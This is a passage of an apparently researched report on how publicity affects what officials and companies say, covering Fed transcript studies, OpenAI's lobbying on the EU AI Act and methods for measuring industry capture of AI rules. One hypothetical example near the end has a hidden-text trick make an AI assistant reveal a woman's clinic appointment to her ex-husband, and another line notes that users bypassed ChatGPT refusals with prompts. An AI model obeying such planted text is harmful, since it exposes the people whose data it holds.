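Ideally, a researcher testing whether publicity changes what people say would record them first when they believe their words will stay private, then again when they know their words will become public. The US Federal Reserve did this by accident. The seven governors and 12 regional reserve bank presidents on its Federal Open Market Committee meet eight times a year to set interest rates. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that staff then erased the tapes.

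In October 1993, members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that staff had typed up recordings of their meetings and kept the copies. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had argued against publication, telling Congress that members needed to try out "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" and that publication would make the meetings bland.

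The economist Ellen Meade and the political scientist David Stasavage were the first to use the change as a test, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They studied 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. At each one Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the others gave their views in turn, and the committee voted. Meade and Stasavage recorded whether each member agreed with the proposal in the discussion and again in the vote. After 1993 members were less likely to disagree aloud, even after allowing for the state of the economy. The rate of dissent in the votes, which had been public all along, did not change. This suggests that publication caused the drop in spoken disagreement, since a general shift of opinion towards Greenspan should have affected the votes too.

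*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) extended the comparison to 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, with 5,570 individual recommendations. It counted members as disagreeing if they wanted an interest rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chair's. Before the change, governors disagreed 29% of the time. Afterwards, disagreement fell by about ten percentage points among governors and about four among regional presidents. Over the whole period, 22% of the recommendations that members made aloud differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes did, so members who disagreed in the meeting usually supported the decision in the official record.

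*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) examines how the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke spoke in meetings from about four years on either side. It separates the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, from the discussion of what to do about interest rates, in which they have to react to the chair and to each other.

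Many things changed during the 1990s, so they also compared newer members with veterans. Publicity should affect newer members more because they have more of a reputation still to make. The right-hand column of the table shows the extra change for a newcomer compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed.

| Discussion | What Hansen and colleagues counted | Average change after November 1993 | Extra change for newcomers |
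|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | Words | +10% (weak evidence) | No clear difference |
| | Questions | No clear change | No clear difference |
| | Numbers mentioned | +53% | +48% |
| Interest rates | Words | +30% | No clear difference |
| | Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| | Questions | −29% | −52% |
| | Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |

Members said more in total but spoke less often and asked fewer questions, which suggests they were reading out prepared remarks. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers brought more data and covered a wider range of subjects than before. In the discussion of interest rates, they covered a narrower range of subjects and were less likely to use language that signalled disagreement with Greenspan. Publicity seems to have made newcomers work harder but also become more timid.

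Hansen and colleagues think the extra work mattered at least as much as the timidity, because after 1993 the other members, particularly Greenspan, were more likely to take up subjects that newcomers had raised. Iaryczower and colleagues also found a net benefit, estimating that members were more likely to recommend the right policy when they expected publication, mainly because they suppressed their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. They found that publicity helped during recessions and did some harm during booms. Nobody can directly observe which recommendation was right, so they inferred it from a statistical model of how members behave, and their estimate depends on the accuracy of that model.

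They also found that once the regional presidents expected publication, their recommendations began to follow unemployment in their own regions. Presidents of regions with higher unemployment than the country as a whole leaned towards lower interest rates, an effect that had not been clear before. The presidents seem to have started speaking to their constituents, a pattern Naurin's negotiation theorists would recognise.

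There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Fed staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, and may have deleted some of the short interruptions that Hansen and colleagues counted. When Hansen and colleagues ran their comparison on an imaginary change in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy rose by a similar amount, though the result was not statistically significant. They also found no significant difference when they applied their comparison between newcomers and veterans to Meade and Stasavage's measure of disagreement.

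Greenspan also used to visit the governors individually in the week before a meeting, and disagreements may have moved into those conversations. That could explain why dissent fell more among the governors than among the presidents, who work in other cities. It explains less of Hansen and colleagues' results, because those became stronger when they looked at the presidents alone.

A company talking to an AI regulator is in a different position from a central banker talking to colleagues. The committee's members were supposed to share a goal, and their words stayed private for five years. The studies apply best to roundtables and working groups, where people are meant to think aloud. They lend some support to Schumer's argument that guests at his AI forums would debate more freely without cameras, but they also suggest that the guests would have prepared better if he had published a transcript.

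### OpenAI and the AI Act

The best-documented comparison of an AI company's public and private statements is Billy Perrigo's 2023 TIME article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Perrigo used freedom-of-information requests to obtain documents from the European Commission about its dealings with OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft.

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials thought OpenAI feared overregulation, but the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

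That September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. The company argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It wanted to be able to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment. It also asked for exceptions in employment and education, for example for a system that drafts job descriptions. OpenAI described its safety measures at length, including a ban on generating images of specific people, and called its approach "industry-leading".

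In public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the company as a supporter of regulation. In May 2023 he told the US Congress that the government should create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems and take licences away from companies that broke safety standards. He then toured world capitals calling for global rules. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures and asked politicians to regulate it, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum.

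OpenAI replied that it had sent the paper at policymakers' request, that it had been commenting on the draft as it then stood, and that the Act had changed substantially since. It also said that it had talked publicly about the technology's growing abilities and that it supported the EU's aim of having AI tools built and used safely.

The reply is fairly strong on whether the two positions contradict each other. Altman was asking for licences for the most powerful systems, and the white paper opposed putting every general-purpose system into a category designed for particular uses. A company could consistently hold both views. They were also expressed eight months apart, and in that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and the debate changed. Altman was open about his dislike of the EU's draft, too. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of it and that OpenAI might stop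 operating in Europe if it couldn't comply. He later withdrew that warning.

The reply is weaker on candour. In his speeches, Altman said that OpenAI wanted rules in general, but the sentences it wanted removed from the EU's draft AI Act were listed in a document that stayed unpublished for nine months. Other groups could have responded to those specific requests if OpenAI had made them in public.

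OpenAI admitted little in private, at least in what Perrigo reports. At another meeting with the Commission, in March 2023, its staff demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and explained that they could adjust the model to refuse to describe how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that researchers had shown that users could get around such refusals with the right prompts. OpenAI may have acknowledged this at the meeting, since the record is only an official's summary, but the documents contain nothing like the frank admission of weakness that people often hope for from a private meeting.

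### Confidential papers on the code of practice

A second set of documents comes from the dispute over the general-purpose AI code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that Meta, Google and Microsoft wrote in early 2025 about the code's second draft. Google and Microsoft sent theirs to EU member state governments.

Most of what the papers contained was also public. In its paper, Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to innovation in the EU. Around the same time, its chief lobbyist was saying openly that the company would not sign without major changes. Google and Microsoft complained in their papers that the draft went beyond the AI Act and would hold back innovation, much as Meta did in public. Google had also publicly cast doubt on whether it would take part. Officials would have learned little from the papers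 about the companies' general attitude that wasn't in the news.

Again the private papers were more specific. Besides asking for the discrimination risk to become optional, Google and Microsoft argued that the checks on copyright in other people's datasets would reverse the burden of proof by making a company show that it had obeyed copyright law, when normally the author has to show that it hadn't. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, told the Swedish ministry in charge of AI policy that copyright was the "make or break" chapter. Public comments seldom state priorities so clearly, and a campaign group for authors could have used this information to decide where to focus.

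Google and Microsoft made their request about discrimination in identical words. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as proof that the two companies, which usually present themselves as competitors, had coordinated their positions in detail. Some coordination seems very likely, because two legal departments would hardly write the same sentence independently, but it need not have involved a direct agreement. Trade associations often circulate model wording to their members, and one company may have copied from another's paper. In any of these cases, a ministry that received both papers could have mistaken one argument for two independent ones. Officials or anyone else can catch this by comparing letters in a public docket.

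The investigation includes no reply from the three companies about the papers. It compares what Google and Microsoft said in private with what Meta said in public, which shows that the industry's message was consistent. But finding out whether Google's message differs between the two settings would require comparing Google's own private and public statements.

In a more recent case, the public and private statements came from the same company. Anthropic made both in the same period, about how much AI was speeding up its research. They didn't contradict each other, but METR learned considerably more from the private one.

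### Why the known cases cannot show how common the gap is

In each of these AI cases, an outsider obtained a private document and thought it interesting enough to write about. A journalist who requests a company's letters and finds that they match its press releases has little reason to write about them, and a campaign group has even less. The cases that reach the public are therefore mostly those in which something looked wrong.

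The number of news articles about companies contradicting their public statements in private may not show how often they do so. Suppose AI companies have sent officials 1,000 confidential papers, and 50 of them contradict what the sender said in public. Journalists obtain 100 at random, find about five contradictions and publish five articles. Now suppose 500 of the papers contain contradictions. Journalists find about 50 in their sample, but editors want only five articles. Readers see five articles in both cases, although contradictions are ten times as common in the second.

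Released documents can also leave out inconsistencies, because officials can withhold commercially sensitive material and a company with something embarrassing to say will probably say it by phone. So the known cases may overstate how often companies are inconsistent and still miss the worst examples.

They also provide almost no evidence about anyone except companies. Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't investigate other campaign groups, and Naurin studied only business lobbyists. A digital rights group that publicly demands a ban but privately tells an official it would accept a warning label would be doing the same thing as the broadcasters of the 1970s, but nobody seems to have a reason to request its emails.

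A fair sample would have to start from a list of decisions chosen before anyone knew what the documents contained. De Bruycker, a political scientist at Maastricht University, took roughly this approach to EU lobbying in general. He analysed interest groups' public statements about 125 legislative proposals in five media outlets, and interviewed 120 organisations. He argues that groups adjust their messages to the policymaker they are targeting and the channel they are using. Because he started from the proposals, groups with nothing to hide were as likely to be included as the others. But interviews depend on what people are willing to say about their own lobbying, and journalists chose which public statements to print.

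For AI, a researcher could take every organisation that lobbied on a given rule, including companies and campaign groups, and ask the institution for all their letters and the minutes of all their meetings. If there were too many, she could draw some at random. She would need to know how many documents the institution had withheld and why. She would then match each private document with a public statement by the same organisation, on the same question and from about the same time. The comparison between OpenAI's white paper and Altman's speeches doesn't meet this standard, because they addressed different questions at different times.

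The people who classify the pairs should not know which statement was private, and at least two of them should judge each pair so that the researcher can report how often they agree. The law students who coded comments on air pollution rules often disagreed, and judging whether two letters conflict is harder. Separating contradictions from omissions and differences of emphasis would also help, because an organisation that tells officials the opposite of what it tells the public has deceived somebody, while one that gives officials more detail may just be answering a more technical question.

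The code of practice would be a good place to compare what organisations say in public and in private, because the Commission holds comment forms from all kinds of participants as well as the minutes of its workshops with model providers. The providers are few enough for a researcher to study all of them, and many have also discussed the code in public.

The result would need careful interpretation because the companies may not have thought of the workshops as private. A provider that believed the AI Office's reported promise to circulate the minutes would have spoken expecting campaign groups and authors to read them. Before 1993, members of the Fed's committee mistakenly believed their discussions would stay private, which is why their transcripts are so useful.

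## How industry influence is measured, and what the evidence shows

A researcher who obtained everything companies had told officials in private would know what the companies wanted, but not whether asking for it made any difference. Officials may have ignored them or already decided to do the same thing. Political scientists have spent decades trying to measure industry influence on US rulemaking, mostly in rules for banks and polluters, and a few researchers now apply similar methods to AI.

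### What it takes to prove capture

According to Carpenter and Moss, anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, clearly enough for someone else to prove the account wrong. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

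The EU code of practice's treatment of discrimination risk shows how hard it is to prove that industry moved a policy away from the public interest. The second draft required every provider to assess this risk. The third made the assessment optional, as Google and Microsoft had requested in confidential papers. An accuser could argue that the public interest required the assessment and that the papers show the companies intended the change. But the companies sent those papers to national governments, which did not write the code. The accuser would need evidence, such as workshop minutes, that the companies' request changed the drafters' minds. She would also have to answer the drafters' argument that other laws protected people from discrimination better.

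Many claims of capture rest on weaker evidence, that a rule matches what the industry wanted. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter argues that such a match could have other causes. Officials may be representing companies as they would represent anyone else, or giving sensible weight to facts about them, such as what a test costs. The industry and the public may also want the same thing. Carpenter and Moss also cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost always find some.

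A revealing document does not prove industry influence either. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the Commission to come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted. A leaked paper in which an AI company boasts of its influence should be read with the same caution.

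The public interest is the hardest part to define. In an essay republished by ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using laws passed by Congress as the benchmark, so that capture means moving policy away from a statute's purpose. That would work fairly well for the code of practice, which is supposed to carry out the AI Act, but not for the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed the Act itself, or for the AI Action Plan, which no statute required.

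Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, is more sceptical. He argues that a claim of capture depends on a guess about what officials would have done without the industry, and that almost anyone can present a policy as serving the public. He found little solid evidence for the classic theory, in which a few companies with a lot at stake defeat a large public whose members each have little to lose, and the large public often does quite well. Carpenter and Moss suspect that a weak form of capture is fairly common, in which industry makes a regulation worse but the public is still better off than with no regulation. On either view, proof that industry had some influence on a rule is not a reason to abolish it.

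People who lose a policy dispute also have a motive to see capture. Coglianese, in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, thinks everyone finds examples because everyone disagrees with some policies. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and argues that losers often apply the label differently from winners. In the dispute over the code of practice, campaigners complained that technology companies had too much access, while Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed the companies. Both complaints could be sincere, but they don't measure how much influence anyone had.

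### Information capture and other routes to influence

An industry can also gain influence by giving officials too much to read. The law professor Wendy Wagner, who led the study of the EPA's air toxics rules, called this "information capture" in a 2010 article. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, participants with more resources gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information.

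US law encourages companies to submit long, detailed comments on proposed rules, because a company that may want to sue has good reason to put every objection in the docket, and the agency must answer the significant ones. Suppose an agency proposes a safety test for AI models and a model provider sends 400 pages on why the test is unreliable. Even if every page is accurate, a patients' group with one lawyer can't check them all. The provider may get its way without bribing, threatening or misleading anybody, because officials with a deadline may find it easier to drop the test than to answer the objections.

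*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of methods, based on interviews with 17 experts on US AI policy. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials work on, came up most often, in 15 interviews. Thirteen experts mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information, which is closest to Wagner's idea. Seven mentioned the status that officials attach to people in the industry, and seven mentioned the media.

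These counts show what experts worry about, not how much influence each method has. The experts interviewed mainly feared that capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. A researcher measuring influence can study weak regulation by comparing a proposed rule with the final one, but she has nothing to compare if officials never propose a rule.

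### Changes after public comments

The most common way to measure influence is to read the proposal, comments and final rule in the open docket and record whether the agency moved in the direction each group wanted. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Business also had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. Tran and colleagues note that some earlier studies had found little evidence of a business advantage.

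Measures of influence need to account for the kind of change an agency made. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies changed the text more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when they wanted a different policy. Objections about an agency's legal authority got the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy. In a count of changes, a company that asks for ten clearer definitions and gets six could therefore look more influential than one that asks for a single exemption and gets it.

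US agencies publish each final rule with a long preamble that discusses the comments, but only the rule itself is binding. In "Hearing, not heeding" (Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory, 2026), Alexander Love used software that compares passages by meaning to track changes in the binding part of rules from 2017 to 2023, and found that about two-thirds of the citations to comments came with no corresponding change. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly from groups with more resources. Love argues that they do this to defend themselves in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Counting how often the preambles mention companies would therefore overestimate the companies' influence.

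Love's measure can also underestimate industry influence. If a trade association likes a proposal and writes to defend it against a consumer group, success means the agency changes nothing. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) is more detailed, comparing the individual obligations in EPA rules with what commenters had asked for. Tran and colleagues cite it among studies that found at best weak associations between the two.

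Like the EPA air toxics study, all these studies start from the proposal and miss whatever the industry achieved earlier. If regulated companies had persuaded officials to leave a duty out of the proposal, their comments might look ineffective because the companies had nothing left to ask for. The method also needs a final rule, and federal agencies have finished few AI rules.

### Meetings and share prices

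In *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, Brian Libgober (2020) studied private meetings without knowing what people said in them. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve required its staff to log every meeting with outsiders about the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. Libgober collected 904 of these logs and 7,709 comments from the Fed's website, and identified which publicly traded companies had met officials or commented on each rule.

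He expected meetings to matter more than comments because meetings reach the people writing the rule while they still have choices to make. His example is a rule on the fees that banks earn from debit card payments. The law required the Fed to make sure the fees were reasonable but left open how. Some advisers wanted standards that card networks could apply themselves, and shops wanted a price ceiling close to zero. The staff chose a ceiling of 12 cents per transaction, the median cost in their survey of 131 banks.

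When the staff presented their proposal, several of the Fed's governors were uncomfortable, and one asked why it put the Fed "in the price-setting business". The proposal then drew 11,000 comments and hostile hearings in Congress, and a bill to repeal it nearly passed the Senate. The Fed kept the ceiling but raised it to about 21 cents. The three staff members most involved had attended over half of the meetings held while they developed the rule, while Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, had attended one.

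To estimate what meetings were worth, Libgober measured how companies' share prices changed after the Fed announced a rule. He timed each press release to the minute, so that other news had little time to affect prices, and divided each price change by how much that share normally moves. He then compared companies that had met officials with their most similar competitors that hadn't, matching them on size, spending on lobbying and political campaigns, the number of lawyers among their senior managers and directors, and the number of analysts following them.

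Libgober found that half an hour after the Fed published a proposal, shares of companies that had met officials were up by about half a standard deviation of their usual movement. Their closest competitors had gained about half as much. The difference was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion in total to the companies that had met officials. Libgober made the same comparison after final rules for companies that had submitted comments. Their shares did somewhat better than those of their competitors in general, but moved almost exactly like those of their closest competitors.

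To check whether the share prices reflected real concessions, he also read 215 comments from these companies and compared the first three requests in each with the final rule. About three-quarters of the companies got at least part of one request, and 5% got all three in full. In the hour after the announcement, shares rose on average for companies that got something and fell for those that got nothing.

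Libgober is cautious about the cause. A company may ask for a meeting because it has an unusually good case, or because the rule affects it more than its competitors in ways his matching did not pick up. Share prices also depend on what investors expected, so a company's shares can rise after a harsh rule if investors feared a harsher one. A gain for the company need not be a loss for the public. The Fed's decision that PayPal and American Express did not run debit card networks spared both companies the new rules, and Libgober thinks it was arguably good for competition too.

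The method would be hard to use on AI. It needs a complete record of meetings, which few of the bodies that deal with AI publish. It also leaves out developers that aren't publicly traded, and a rule on AI models may have only a small effect on Google's share price compared with everything else that moves it.

Researchers can also measure influence without share prices, by comparing a rule before and after the White House reviews it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, did this for more than 1,500 regulations. Rules were more likely to change during the review if interest groups had lobbied. This was also true if only business groups had lobbied, but not if only public interest groups had. The changes could still be ones the lobbyists hadn't asked for. For evidence that lobbying affected the content, Haeder and Yackee turned to individual examples. In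 some of these it seems to have done so, which supports the idea that late meetings can matter as well as early ones.

### Lobbying papers and the Digital Omnibus

Campaign groups usually measure influence by comparing an industry's requests with the official text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) does this for the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals of November 2025, including the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table shows five of its comparisons. Dot Europe, DigitalEurope, CCIA and ITI are trade associations whose members include large technology companies.

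| Subject | What industry asked for | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Registering AI systems that their makers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Dot Europe: no registration if the maker justifies the exemption. DigitalEurope: abolish registration of AI systems altogether | No registration for these systems |
| Delaying the high-risk duties | CCIA and DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after standards or similar help appear. Meta: pause the whole AI Act | Six or twelve months after the Commission confirms that help is available, with fixed final dates |
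| Using sensitive personal data to find bias in AI | Google and ITI: allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Allow it beyond high-risk systems |
| Refusing people's requests to see their own data | Google: allow it if the request would take disproportionate effort | Allow it if the person is abusing the right, which the company must prove |
| Cookies that track website visitors | Google: drop the separate rule on consent, or exempt low-risk uses such as measuring a site's own audience | Move part of the rule into data protection law and exempt sites measuring their own audience |

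Some matches are closer than others. On cookies, the Commission's exemption is close to one that Google suggested. On registration, the Commission did what Dot Europe wanted but much less than DigitalEurope wanted. On access to personal data, Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests because of the effort involved, while the Commission based refusal on the person's reason for asking. The proposal moved in Google's direction, but the German government had also pressed for that change, so it would be difficult to show that Google's paper was the reason.

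Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl are more cautious about some causal claims than others. They say that insurers' lobbying "seems" to have been decisive in weakening the rules on fully automated decisions. Their evidence is a submission in which Insurance Europe, the insurers' association, asked for something similar. This shows what the insurers wanted, but not that the Commission would have left the rules alone without their lobbying. The two groups also report that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million to €151 million in two years. Spending measures the industry's effort, not its influence, since companies might spend more because they were losing.

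A bigger weakness is that the comparison covers only requests that resemble the proposal. A report listing ten granted requests would look the same whether companies had made 12 requests and mostly succeeded or made 200 and mostly failed. A fairer comparison would list every request by every side, including consumer groups and trade unions, and check how many of each side's requests the Commission adopted. It would also need the Commission's earlier internal drafts, because officials may have written an article before the matching request arrived.

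The report does not include a reply from the Commission, which publicly justified the AI changes largely by pointing to the late technical standards. The late standards are another possible cause of the delay, because officials who knew about them would not have needed a lobbyist to tell them that companies weren't ready. They don't explain the register changes as well, because the register had no connection with the standards. The Commission has told other critics that no single group can dominate policymaking, but that doesn't explain why a particular article resembles a particular paper.

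Many of the papers that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote were public answers to the Commission's call for evidence, so the comparison can't show whether private meetings gave companies anything extra. It does show that outsiders can learn much of what an industry wants through a public channel, even one open for only four weeks.

### The evidence that commenters supplied on AI

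Tran and colleagues measured influence at an earlier point in the process, by examining what evidence different groups gave US officials in comments on AI, whether or not the officials used it. If information capture works through comments, companies should be supplying more technical material than everyone else.

The researchers studied 40 dockets that had received 13,698 comments. They removed comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with extra attachments and near-identical letters from mass comment campaigns. That left 2,664 comments. A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited in links, footnotes or reference lists. When the researchers checked its output against comments they had marked by hand, it had found between 81% and 90% of the citations, and about 80% of what it extracted was correct.

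Longer comments usually cite more sources, so a simple count would mostly show who writes the most. The researchers instead used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor matters while holding the others constant, to predict the number of sources in a comment from its length and the type of organisation that wrote it. The regression also accounts for some dockets inviting more citations than others and some organisations always using many footnotes. Otherwise, one university that used many footnotes in its comments on twenty dockets could make all universities look more scholarly than they are.

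In the model, a business comment of typical length cites about four sources. Multiplying that figure by the published ratio for each of the other groups gives the predicted numbers below.

| Commenter | Predicted sources in a comment of typical length | Ratio to a business | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 |
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 |
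| Government body | 8.6 | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 |
| University | 9.6 | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 |

Businesses clearly cite fewer sources than the four groups below them in the table. The differences among those four are too uncertain to rank them. A comment twice as long as another cites about 2.4 times as many sources.

The groups also cited different kinds of sources. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited laws and court cases about three times as often as businesses did, but did not cite significantly more research. Businesses mostly cited websites, which ranged from detailed technical reports to company blogs. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations may divide the work, with the associations supplying the legal arguments.

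They found no reliable difference between groups in how much commenters cited their own work, although they had also expected businesses to do this more than others, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. Thirty-eight organisations, about 5% of those in this part of the study, made more than half of all self-citations. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

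Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. In their data, industry did not overwhelm officials with research. Any risk seemed to come from a few organisations, of several types, that repeatedly cite themselves. Companies calling for "evidence-based" policy supplied less evidence than most other organisations, and the researchers suspect that the call may be a way to delay regulation.

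The study is a weaker test of Wagner's idea than this suggests. She was concerned about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes volume from the calculation. Businesses sent 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments such as reports, where a company might put most of its technical material. That was reasonable for a study of what people cite, but an official would still have received the attachments.

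Counting sources also misses the information that gives companies their advantage. An AI developer that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing, even though only it could supply those facts, while a university can cite forty papers that the agency's staff have already read. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used each source and could not test whether the sources influenced officials.

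### Whether companies keep their evidence for private channels

Companies may cite little in public because they give their evidence to officials elsewhere. Tran and colleagues point out that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. A survey they cite found that 115 former EPA regulators valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. If officials want data and companies know it, companies have a good reason to supply it through some channel.

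For example, according to a Fed meeting log, four people from Visa and two from a law firm met 11 Fed staff on 5 August 2010, two weeks after the Dodd–Frank Act became law, to discuss debit card fees. They presented a study of what card programmes cost banks and explained how Visa had collected the figures. The Fed later posted the non-confidential part of the handout. A researcher who counted citations in the docket would have missed this evidence, which reached the staff months before anyone could comment on a proposal.

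The meeting about bank cards is a single example, and other explanations fit the AI dockets equally well. Companies may consider their own experience sufficient evidence, or leave research to their trade associations. They may also submit comments mainly to put their objections on record for a lawsuit, which doesn't require many citations.

To choose between these explanations, a researcher could count the evidence in matching public and private documents, the same kind of sample that would test candour. Companies' private papers should contain much more evidence per page than their public comments if they save it for private use, and about as little if they mostly rely on their own authority. The researcher would need the same documents from universities and campaign groups for comparison, because everyone may bring more detail to a meeting. She would also have to count a company's own data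 as evidence.

The Surface Transportation Board's 2018 decision to allow private meetings during rulemaking could provide a second test. If companies move their evidence into private meetings when they can, the evidence in railways' written comments should have declined after the decision, relative to comments to agencies whose rules stayed the same. A complete move is unlikely, because Libgober found that companies that lobbied the Fed in one way tended to use the other ways too, but a company can still submit a comment and keep its best figures for the meeting.

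Researchers may also be studying the wrong decisions. Engstrom thinks rulemaking is better protected from capture than most of what agencies do, because the procedure is public and opponents can alert Congress. He worries more about smaller decisions that agencies usually make without inviting comments, such as whether to investigate a company or settle a case. Colorado's attorney general, for example, has said he will concentrate at first on the worst violations of the state's new AI rules. If a lender privately persuades his staff in 2027 that its use of software is not among them, researchers will have no draft, comment or final text to compare.

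## Whose views go missing, and at which step

Studies of influence compare groups that told officials something, so they miss people who never wrote or whose letters officials set aside before classifying them. Suppose the hidden-text trick has already worked once on Calder's assistant, which revealed the time of a woman's next clinic appointment to her ex-husband. When she complained, nobody could tell her which company was responsible. Neither Calder nor the model provider has a reason to mention this in a letter, so officials will probably learn of it only if she writes. She would have to hear about the consultation, find time to answer, get an invitation if the channel required one, and fit her story into the form. Officials would then have to keep her answer when they sorted the replies, publish it and respond to it.

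### Hearing of the call and finding time to answer

Aaronson and Moreno followed three government consultations through most of these steps: Australia's call on responsible AI, the US one on open model weights, and a consultation by Colombia's science ministry on a draft AI roadmap.

| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Nine weeks | Five weeks | Just over a week |
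| Responses | 510, of which 447 published | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 161 (36%) | 241 (74%) | 1 (1%) |
| Universities and think tanks | 66 (15%) | 25 (8%) | 42 (58%) |
| Companies and business associations | 136 (30%) | 39 (12%) | 18 (25%), including unions |
| Non-profits | 65 (15%) | 17 (5%) | 3 (4%) |
| Government and others | 19 (4%) | 4 (1%) | 9 (12%) |

Australia received about one submission for every 50,000 people, Colombia one for every 700,000, and the United States one for every million. Some of that gap comes from the consultations' subjects, since many more people have a view on responsible AI than on model weights. The countries also categorized respondents differently. Colombia's form sorted people by where they worked, so a lecturer writing on her own behalf would count as academia.

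None of the three governments advertised widely. In the US, the official in charge, Alan Davidson, announced the call in speeches at Washington think tanks, and his agency published a notice in the Federal Register. People could reply online, by post or by telephone, but someone who didn't follow Washington policy had little chance of hearing about the call. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the respondents were insiders. Their conclusion is hard to confirm, because a third of the 241 individual respondents wrote anonymously and some gave only a profession, such as "artist".

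Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the call, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry's social media post went out five days before the deadline. The ministry told the researchers that it had also invited various state bodies to respond, and it had consulted academics and industry leaders earlier. The short window therefore mainly hurt people the ministry didn't already know.

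Australia did the most outreach, with a longer window and live events. It also got unplanned publicity when, during the consultation, a royal commission published its report on Robodebt, a government scheme that had used an automated system to claim debts unlawfully from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians more willing to write, so the higher response can't be credited to the outreach alone.

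Someone who hears of a call may still decide that answering is pointless. According to an OECD survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32% of people in member countries think it likely that their government would adopt opinions given in a consultation. Answering also takes expertise. The US notice listed nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. None of the questions offered an obvious place for the complaint of the woman whose appointment leaked.

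### Invitations and forms

Invitation-only channels remove the problem of publicity, but the organiser decides whom to invite. During the drafting of the EU code of practice, for example, civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. An individual patient would rarely get an invitation, so she would depend on an organisation to speak for her.

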